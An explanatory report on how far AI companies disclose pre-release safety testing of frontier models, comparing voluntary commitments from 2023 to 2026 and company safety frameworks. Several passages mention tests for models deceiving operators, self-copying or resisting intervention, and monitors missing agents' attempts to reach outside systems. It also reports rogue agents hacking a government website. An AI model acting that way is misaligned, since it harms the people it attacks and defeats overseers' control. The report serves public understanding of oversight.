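# Do AI companies disclose the testing of their models before release? Voluntary commitments and what firms have reported

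## What is pre-release testing, and what could a company disclose about it?

Pre-release testing is the examination of an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it. Official texts often call it "pre-deployment testing". The company that builds a model tests it, and for some models a government institute or a private evaluator also tests it. Since July 2023 the leading AI companies have signed voluntary commitments on safety, which are public promises that no law requires them to make or keep. Several of these commitments include some openness about testing. The degree of openness is hard to determine, because a company can disclose that a test took place but withhold its terms, results and consequences.

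The models at issue are frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Because frontier AI can serve many purposes, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes, testers cannot simply check a model against its intended use. The boundary of this class moves with each new release, and officials have defined it differently. The White House aimed the first joint commitments, which seven companies made in July 2023, at models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Ee and O'Brien highlight this phrase in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Read literally, it excludes a model that only equals its strongest rival. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, US security agencies use a classified benchmark of hacking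 ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". The order does not publicly define that term, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), so outsiders cannot work out which models it covers.

### What the tests look for

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of Britain's testing body, listed four areas to evaluate: abilities that could help a malicious user, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of a system's safeguards, and loss of human control. The government later narrowed the societal area, and since June 2025 the US testing body has used a shorter list.

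Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological or chemical weapon. Testers look for "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US government's testing centre and released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts curated the questions, on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the knowledge they test, such as how to synthesise a protein, could lead to a beneficial material or a harmful one. Scale scored the accuracy of each model's answers, compared the model's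 judgement of a question's severity with the experts' judgement, and checked whether the model answered anyway, which the models mostly did. Accuracy on written questions is only indirect evidence of uplift, because such tests don't involve novices trying to make anything.

Scale also keeps the questions away from the models. Models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the general ability the score should reflect. An evaluator therefore has a legitimate reason to publish a score but withhold the test.

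Safeguard tests examine the measures that should stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. The UK government envisaged tests ranging from automated or manual attacks on a complete system to close study of a single protective component. Testing by attack is often called "red-teaming".

Capability tests and safeguard tests need different set-ups. Testers measuring what a model can do are better off with its safeguards removed, because a refusal hides the underlying ability. Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in May that the American centre has said developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed for this reason. To check whether the safeguards hold, testers need them switched on, in the form the public will get. One tester can therefore find that a model gives detailed help with a weapon while another finds that the same model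 declines, and both can be right.

The remaining kind of test checks whether a model acts against its instructions. In 2023 the British government cited abilities such as deceiving human operators, copying itself without help and adapting to people's attempts to intervene. These tests have become more important with the spread of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps without a person prompting each one. They are also hard to score. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent booking a flight in the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. A tester who checks only that the booking exists may miss a huge mistake that the agent made on the way. The tester needs a record of every step, and it is up to the company whether outsiders get one.

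None of these tests can show that a model is safe. The UK government acknowledged at the outset that evaluations may miss the limits of a system's abilities and may not establish that safeguards work, and it said it would not label any system "safe". A clean result means that the testers found no problem in the time they had, using the methods they chose. Readers need to know both the time and the methods to judge how much the result means.

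### Who runs them

In 2023, the British government observed that large AI companies did most evaluations of the most advanced systems themselves, and that nobody outside could verify the results. This was much of the argument for creating public testing bodies.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The UK government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and gave it its present name on 14 February 2025. In the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, linked the new name to a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime; the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle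 also said its work would stay the same, which is hard to reconcile with a founding paper that listed biased outputs among the subjects for evaluation.

UK AISI is a directorate of the science and technology department, not a regulator. It takes no responsibility for release decisions and cannot compel a company to hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how this leaves its access to models vulnerable. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their reviews, and access resumed after 17 days. British ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access on a wide scale.

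The American body has changed its name twice. The US Department of Commerce announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its tasks, set out in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, were to sign voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By late October 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name presumably follows from a September 2026 order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence"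 with "Super Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order applies the new term to the same technologies as the old one. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI is small. The Associated Press reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026. Executive Order 14409 also sets up a separate, classified assessment of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first "trusted partners"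 receive them.

The last group is third-party evaluators, organisations outside both the company and government that test its models or check its safety controls. The British firm Apollo Research is one. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted such firms as a check on their own safety practices. But the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or dispense with their evaluations altogether. UK AISI is in much the same position, since it also tests what a company chooses to show it.

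### Five things a company could disclose

Companies usually tell the public about testing in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card. Even a long card may leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the outside testing.

The least a company can disclose is that a named outside body tested a named model. Even this is often disclosed only in part. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models, but did not specify all of them, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A total number of evaluations is even less informative. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased systems, but no one could tell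 from that number alone whether a given model had been evaluated.

A company could also disclose which version of the model outside testers had, how long they had it, and whether it had safeguards. The version matters because a company may keep training a model after the testers have finished. Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023 that the White House commitments did not specify whether outside experts would see the model as it stood just before release or an earlier version. The company could also say whether testers had access to the record of an agent's steps, which matters for the reason shown by Kapoor's flight-booking example.

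An outside test can be genuine but come too late to influence a release, so its timing needs to be considered separately. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for assessments both before and after release, so an agreement alone does not show when a particular test took place. "Release" can also refer to different stages. A company may use a model for its own work for months (internal deployment), then give it to selected partners, and only later open it to everyone. A test done before the model is open to everyone may still come after the first two stages.

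Most people would expect "disclosing a test" to mean publishing its findings. These range from a single sentence of reassurance, through a score, to a full account of what the testers tried and what happened. A company could keep its methods secret and still disclose results, for example by publishing a score without the details that would help an attacker.

To connect testing with safety, a company would have to disclose what it changed as a result. It may have strengthened a safeguard, delayed the release, restricted who could use the model, or changed nothing. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the 2023 commitments did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release, or even whether senior staff had to see them first. Three years later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found a similar gap in the British arrangements. Voluntary cooperation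 there does not guarantee any action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

### Who receives the information

A company may disclose all five things without the public learning any of them, because it can share information with a government, a board or other companies but not with the public. This is restricted sharing, and each of these audiences has its own use for the information.

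A government may need details that would be dangerous to publish. It may also pass information on. The UK government planned for its institute to share outcomes with other countries where that was safe, and to act as a go-between for companies that can't talk freely because of competition law and trade secrets. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of September 2026, gave boards a role too. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that independent board-level committees are to receive outside auditors' reports and see that the company fixes the shortcomings. Rival companies can also use information about a technique that defeats safeguards, since the same technique may work on their own models. The 2023 signatories agreed to share such findings with one another, and within days four of them founded an industry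 body, the Frontier Model Forum.

A true statement about testing may give readers little information. Suppose a company releases a model named Heron, and the only line on outside testing in its system card is "tested by external experts". Either of the following histories would make that line true.

| | Thin testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Four chemists on short contracts | UK AISI and a third-party evaluator |
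| Terms | Two days with an early version, safeguards on | Five weeks with the final version, safeguards on and then off |
| Timing | Five months before release, with further training afterwards | Finished ten days before release |
| Findings | Nothing alarming in a few dozen questions | A reliable way round the chemical-weapons safeguard |
| What the company changed | Nothing | Rebuilt the safeguard and had the testers attack it again |

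The line on the card names no tester, so a reader cannot even tell who took part. If the company added "including UK AISI", a reader could rule out the left-hand column but would still not know about the bypass or the repair. Meanwhile, British officials might hold the full report, Heron's board might have read a summary, and two competitors might have patched the same weakness in their own models.

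## What have companies jointly promised to disclose?

Between July 2023 and November 2026, companies and governments produced six joint texts relevant to the testing of frontier models. Companies signed some, while governments wrote others and invited companies to follow them. The oldest is still the most specific about what a company should publish when it releases a model. The later texts added company policies, outside auditors and warnings about incidents, but they often direct the information to a government or a board.

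### The White House commitments, July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first joint commitments on 21 July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets them out in eight clauses, and the sixth contains the main promise of openness. The companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new model they released to the public, as long as the model was powerful enough to fall within the scope of the commitments. Each report should include:

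- the safety evaluations the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose";
- significant limits on the model's performance that affect where people should use it;
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks such as unfairness and bias;
- the results of the adversarial testing, or red-teaming, that the company used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment.

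The exception for irresponsible disclosure covers safety evaluations but not the results of adversarial testing. On a strict reading, a company could withhold its measurement of how much a model helps with a biological weapon but would have to publish what its red-teamers found when they attacked the same model. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because describing a successful attack is often more dangerous. The clause also names nobody to decide what is "responsible", so the company that ran the test decides.

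In the preamble, the White House described a broader duty to test models, submit them to external testing, assess their risks and make the results of those assessments public, with no exception for dangerous findings. But the preamble is the government's introduction to the companies' commitments, so quoting it as the companies' promise overstates what they agreed to in clause 6.

In clause 1, companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of models within scope, drawing on independent experts. The areas to test included biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, a model's use of tools and control of physical systems, and its capacity to copy itself. Companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the reports under clause 6. Under the two clauses, readers should be able to learn how the testing worked and what it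 found. The clauses don't require a company to identify the external testers or say how long they had and which version they saw.

Two more clauses cover information that companies need not make public. Under clause 2, companies "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease an older worry that antitrust law would limit such cooperation between competitors. Under clause 4, companies are to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes. Those reports go to the company, which does not promise to publish them.

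Clause 6 requires a report only when a company makes a "public release" of a model. A company that uses a model only for its own work does not have to report on it, however long it does so, and it is unclear whether a company must report when it gives a model to a few chosen customers. The clause also sets no deadline. A report published three months after the model would arguably comply, but by then it would be of little use to someone deciding whether to adopt the model.

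The clause covers only models beyond the "current industry frontier", but the White House did not say whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. It listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of what was then available. A company could defend either reading. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every large model since, because nearly all of them outperform GPT-4. If it means the date of each release, the company in second place never has to report.

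The commitments have no end date, but the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. According to the reporters O'Brien and Miller, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, who had already promised legislation, said he would build on the pledges. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company would go further and support a licensing regime for highly capable models. Some experts and smaller competitors worried that such regulation would favour the companies already in the lead.

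Others doubted how much the pledges would change. In CNAS (2023), Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, distinguished between doing something on paper and doing it well enough to reduce the main risks. He was thinking mainly of security, but the same problem affects the reports. Clause 6 lists their contents but sets no minimum level of detail, so a company can cover each item in one sentence.

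### The September 2023 version

Eight more companies joined on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later scored the conduct of all 16 companies. The new signatories signed a slightly different document from the first seven.

The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September text, keeps the clause on public reports word for word but changes the scope. It covers models more powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model. This is much stricter for a company behind the leaders, which has to report on each new best model of its own even if a competitor has a better one. The scope still leaves gaps. If a company released its strongest model in March and a smaller, cheaper version in June, it would not have to report on the June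 model, even if millions of people used it. It also would not have to report on a specialised model that is excellent at hacking but weaker overall. The September text does not extend the new scope to the companies that signed in July.

The second group also obtained some qualifications. Red-teaming and information sharing are to be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and "contractual obligations", and companies need to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to a model's abilities and use. The contractual exception could matter a good deal, because a company can write confidentiality into its contracts and then cite them. But the exception does not appear in clause 6, so a company could not use it to justify leaving test results out of a public report.

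### Hiroshima and Bletchley, autumn 2023

American officials always meant the commitments to have influence abroad. They consulted 20 governments while drafting them, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and presented them as a complement to three efforts abroad: the Hiroshima Process, which Japan led within the G7 group of rich democracies, Britain's forthcoming summit at Bletchley Park, and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that India chaired.

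On 30 October 2023, the G7 governments published the Hiroshima code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. No company signed it that day. Its disclosure provisions are similar to clause 6 of the White House commitments. They call for a public report on every significant new release, with red-teaming results and details of the evaluations for safety, security and societal risks. The code adds human rights risks to the subjects that evaluations should cover. It does not call for developers to name their outside testers.

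For more than a year there was no common way to tell who was following the code. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting framework for it. Companies that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire about how they identify, test for and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the questions cover general practices, so a company can describe its red-teaming programme in full without saying what it found in any particular model.

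The Bletchley statement on safety testing came three days after the code, on 2 November 2023. The summit's British chair issued it to record what a group of governments and leading companies had agreed, so it has no company signatures. The participants supported testing new models before and after release, with governments taking a larger part. The statement has governments sharing results with one another, much as Britain planned for its new institute, so it counts as restricted sharing. The separate Bletchley Declaration, which only governments endorsed, encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing dangerous capabilities. This was a request from governments, and it concerned plans more than results.

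### The Seoul commitments, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Nine of the original 16 signatories had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), Mistral AI (France), xAI (United States) and Zhipu.ai (China). *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy, gives the text in eight numbered clauses under three "outcomes".

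This definition of frontier AI is broader than the one from July 2023 because it includes models that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them. The companies' main promise was to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

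The Seoul commitments on transparency come under Outcome 3. In clause VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the first six clauses, which cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and internal accountability. A company that says it assessed a model before release and found its risks below its thresholds has disclosed something about implementation, and the clause doesn't clearly require it to publish the scores behind that statement. The report promised in 2023 was about a model, while the Seoul promise is mainly about the company's own policy and whether the company follows it.

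Clause VII also exempts companies from being transparent where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The test of proportion could apply to both grounds or only to commercial information. If it applies to both, a company must weigh even a security concern against the public's interest in knowing. If it applies only to commercial information, any increase in risk, however slight, is enough to justify withholding information. The exception for commercial sensitivity was new, since the White House commitments had none for public reports.

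A company that withholds information on these grounds should still share it with "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate". The home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI is the United States. UK AISI can therefore receive the details from these companies only as another trusted actor, if the company thinks that appropriate. The White House's reported request in September 2026 that companies withhold new models from UK AISI would not have conflicted with Clause VII.

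Clause VIII is the closest thing in the six texts to a promise to disclose outside participation. Companies are to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. The exceptions in clause VII don't apply. But a company that involves no outsiders can satisfy the clause by saying so, and a company that does involve them can describe the arrangement once, in its framework, without saying which models the outsiders tested. The line "tested by external experts" in the system card of Heron, the invented model, might well be enough for clause VIII, though it would not meet the 2023 commitments because it contains no results.

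The Seoul commitments also do not require companies to have outside testing. When assessing risks, companies "should" consider the results of evaluations by third parties and governments "as appropriate". The columnist Olson wrote in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe* that Bletchley and Seoul had secured specific commitments from large companies to test their systems with a network of safety institutes. This overstates the Seoul text, which does not mention such a network and lets each company choose who does the testing.

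The companies also affirmed a list of existing best practices that repeats the headings of the White House clauses almost exactly, including public reporting of capabilities and limitations. Seven new companies thereby endorsed public reporting, but the list omitted the details that had made clause 6 demanding, namely the safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. The companies also promised to disclose any changes in their approach to the commitments and give reasons publicly. This is one of the firmer duties in the document, because a company can decide how much to disclose about a test, but it plainly breaks this promise if it drops a threshold from its framework without saying so.

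The frameworks were due by the French summit in February 2025, which added no further promises about testing. Sixty countries signed a general statement that Olson thought did almost nothing for safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, said the summit should have turned the Bletchley and Seoul promises into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results.

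### The White House Accord, September 2026

The next joint American text appeared more than two years after Seoul. In early August 2026, the leading companies met officials at the White House about a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. But the agreement that followed on 29 September was public, and President Trump posted a copy on his social network.

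Its full title is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Six executives signed it with Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. The document is about a page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company is to have four "layers of controls and audits":

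1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep it from hacking into systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended;
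4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company deals with the issues they raise.

None of the four layers includes a duty to publish, and the reports go to the board committee. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the same clauses. A legal analysis in the National Law Review also concludes that companies need not publish the audit reports, and that the accord sets no requirements for what auditors report or what the public may see. The government doesn't receive the reports either, and no federal agency supervises compliance, so the accord lacks even the restricted sharing with home governments that companies accepted in Seoul.

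The accord predicts that its four layers will give each company, its customers and the public confidence in the technology. The public's confidence would have to rest on the company's word, because a company could keep every promise in the accord without publishing what its auditor finds. For example, an auditor might find in May that a company's monitoring misses half of its agents' attempts to reach outside systems. The auditor could tell the board committee, and the committee could have the monitoring repaired by July, without anyone else hearing of it.

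Publishing an audit report would also reveal less than one might expect, because the auditor examines the controls. The report could confirm that a company's monitoring worked as designed without showing how much the model would help someone build a weapon. But the accord's controls apply during training as well as deployment, whether or not the company has released the model to the public, which clause 6 of the 2023 commitments does not cover. This broader coverage makes sense given recent events. In Bloomberg's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland linked public anxiety to hacks by rogue OpenAI agents, one of which targeted an Australian government website.

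Accounts also differ on how firmly the document binds the companies. Republic World said it "mandates" the four layers, while Eastland said companies "should" implement them. The signatories said each of their companies was committed to the controls and audits whether or not the law required them. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and said it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

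Reactions ranged from approval to mockery. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in each company's technology. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, also considered it a positive step in many ways, but said it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The National Law Review's analysis welcomed the principle that managers should not be the only people who judge their own controls, but warned that the public might have to rely on companies' statements that they had passed. It also questioned how independent an auditor can be when the company chooses and pays it.

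It was still a change for this administration. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Eastland reported that officials distrusted the likely evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement with many supporters who favour slowing AI development. The change was smaller for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both already committed to independent evaluators.

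### The Paris Call, November 2026

On 9 November, six weeks after the accord, President Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom attended by video. It ended with a declaration that brought back the promise to publish findings. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Hiroshima process and the Seoul commitments among the work it builds on. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the same declaration and lists the signatories.

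The signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them, and to create a shared public repository. No earlier joint text had offered either. Without a common format, outsiders cannot compare the scores of two companies that test for the same danger with different questions. Global News suggested that the format would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own models.

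The declaration's details weaken this promise. The repository "could" include red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results, so none of these is certain to be in it. The declaration does not define "non-sensitive" or specify who decides what is sensitive, and it sets no date for the first publication. It refers to "our evaluations", meaning the signatories' own, so an evaluator that has not signed has promised nothing. It is unclear whether a company that commissions a test from such an evaluator should treat the findings as its own.

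A separate clause, which applies only to developers, commits them to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", but doesn't specify who should receive the information. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which summarizes the declaration using the French presidency's press statement, describes this as a commitment to inform the public. That is the natural reading, and probably what the French government intended. But a company that gave the information only to a regulator could point out that the clause omits the word "publicly", which appears in the 2023 commitments.

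The same clause commits developers to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second condition lets a company keep any terms it has already agreed with its evaluators, including limits on what they may publish. Elsewhere in the declaration, all signatories commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" under the oversight of national authorities, with no such conditions. The declaration does not explain how the two passages fit together.

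The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on cyber incidents and losses of control among companies and governments, but they do not include the public. They will also explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. Developers promise to have ways to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Findings that a company withheld might eventually come out through those channels, although officials would receive them first.

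Accounts of who signed differ. The Dutch government lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Canadian prime minister's office, as relayed in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI. The office also names four civil society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri).

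The Dutch list most likely confuses attendance with signature. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the leaders of eight countries joined Macron's meeting, but it lists only six states as signatories. Those eight countries plus France are the nine on the Dutch list. Government statements also support this explanation. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Finland's president confirmed his country's support for the declaration, while Downing Street confirmed only that the British prime minister had taken part, and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Six states and ten companies is therefore the better-supported count, though it may grow because the declaration remains open to new signatories.

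BetaKit reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary attended the meeting. Neither xAI nor Nvidia is on either list of companies. Of the six companies in the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call. Both also signed the July 2023 and Seoul commitments. If the repository opens with its present members, readers will not be able to use it to compare OpenAI's models with Google's.

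Sixteen companies from several countries had already made joint commitments in Seoul, so it is hard to accept the French presidency's claim that the declaration was the first to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. The declaration is more unusual in that heads of government and chief executives put their names to the same promises, so governments have also agreed to publish findings.

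Critics focused on enforcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration "lacks teeth", and also notes that the companies had agreed no shared limits on risk. In Canada, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow them up. Macron had described the outcome more favourably, saying that everyone had committed to better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models.

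The critics have the stronger case on disclosure. Libnanews observed that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or sanctions. A signatory that publishes nothing for a year can say it is still working on the format. But the promise of a repository is easier to check than most of the earlier wording, because anyone can see whether the repository exists and what each signatory has put in it.

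### The six texts compared

The table compares the six texts on the five things a company could disclose about outside testing. "No" means the text contains no promise to tell the public. None of the six would oblige a company to say which version of a model outsiders tested or when they tested it.

| Text | Who tested which model | Terms of the test | Timing | Findings | What the company changed |
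|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July and September 2023 | No | In part: red-teaming procedures | No | Yes: results of adversarial tests, and safety evaluations as far as "responsible" | No |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | No | No | No | Yes: details of evaluations and results of red-teaming | No |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | No | No | No | No: governments share results with one another | No |
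| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | In part: how outsiders are involved, "if at all", but not for each model | No | No | Unclear: how the company carries out its risk assessments, with exceptions | In part: how it applies safeguards, with exceptions |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | No | No | No: reports go to a board committee | No: the board committee oversees repairs |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Possibly: red-teaming protocols "could" enter the repository | No | Yes: "non-sensitive" findings in a standard format | No |

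## What do companies' own safety policies promise to disclose?

The Seoul commitments left each company to write its own safety framework, so most of the detail about what a company will disclose is in that document. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR, an evaluator that proposed such policies in 2023, sets out their main clauses in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks for the civil society group SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They also named six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral AI and Inflection AI.

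The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and xAI differ considerably in the verbs they use about disclosure. A company that says it "will" publish something has made a promise that outsiders can check, while one that says it "aims to" has only stated an intention, and one that says it "may" has promised nothing. Conditions matter as much as verbs, because a company can say it "will" publish something under a condition that it judges for itself.

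Anthropic's current clauses come from version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026. The other five companies' clauses are those in force in December 2025. Some of that wording may have changed since, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise to revisit their frameworks at least once a year and Microsoft discusses changes every six months.

### Publishing results

Anthropic makes the most detailed promise, which goes well beyond clause 6 of the White House commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "will publish" a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models available to the public on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only internally if Anthropic has determined that they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research than the models in earlier reports. For each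 model, Anthropic promises to give its evaluation results, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report.

The weak point is timing, since a Risk Report does not accompany each new model. Anthropic will publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For an internal model, it has 30 days after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. If staff start using such a model on 1 March and the company decides on 1 May that the risks are significantly greater, the analysis is due by 31 May, three months after the model went into use.

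Anthropic can redact a Risk Report to comply with the law or with contracts, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy. The September 2023 White House text does not let contracts limit a public report. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and "aims" to give a brief reason for it. Readers can then see where something is missing, which none of the joint texts guarantees.

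OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also states firmly that the company "will release information" about its test results for "major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the evaluations in each category of danger it tracks, and its reasons for deploying the model. If a model passes OpenAI's High threshold, meaning it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, the company will also describe the safeguards. The clause does not define "major", and it allows OpenAI to redact or summarise where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities, limitations, relevant evaluations and risk classification, while taking care with dangerous and commercially sensitive details.

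Meta and xAI promise less. Meta commits to documentation such as model cards, but Stelling and colleagues found little detail on what risk information these would include. They read xAI's framework as a commitment to share evaluation results, but gave it a low mark for this. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does not commit the company to publishing results. It does not cancel Google's 2023 promise of public reports, but it does not mention that promise either.

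### Naming outside testers

In the clauses METR compiled, none of these six companies promises to name the outside body that tested a particular model. The rules for Risk Reports in Anthropic's current policy contain no such promise either. A Risk Report will include evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", but Anthropic reserves the right to redact sensitive details about organisations it works with, which could include a tester's identity.

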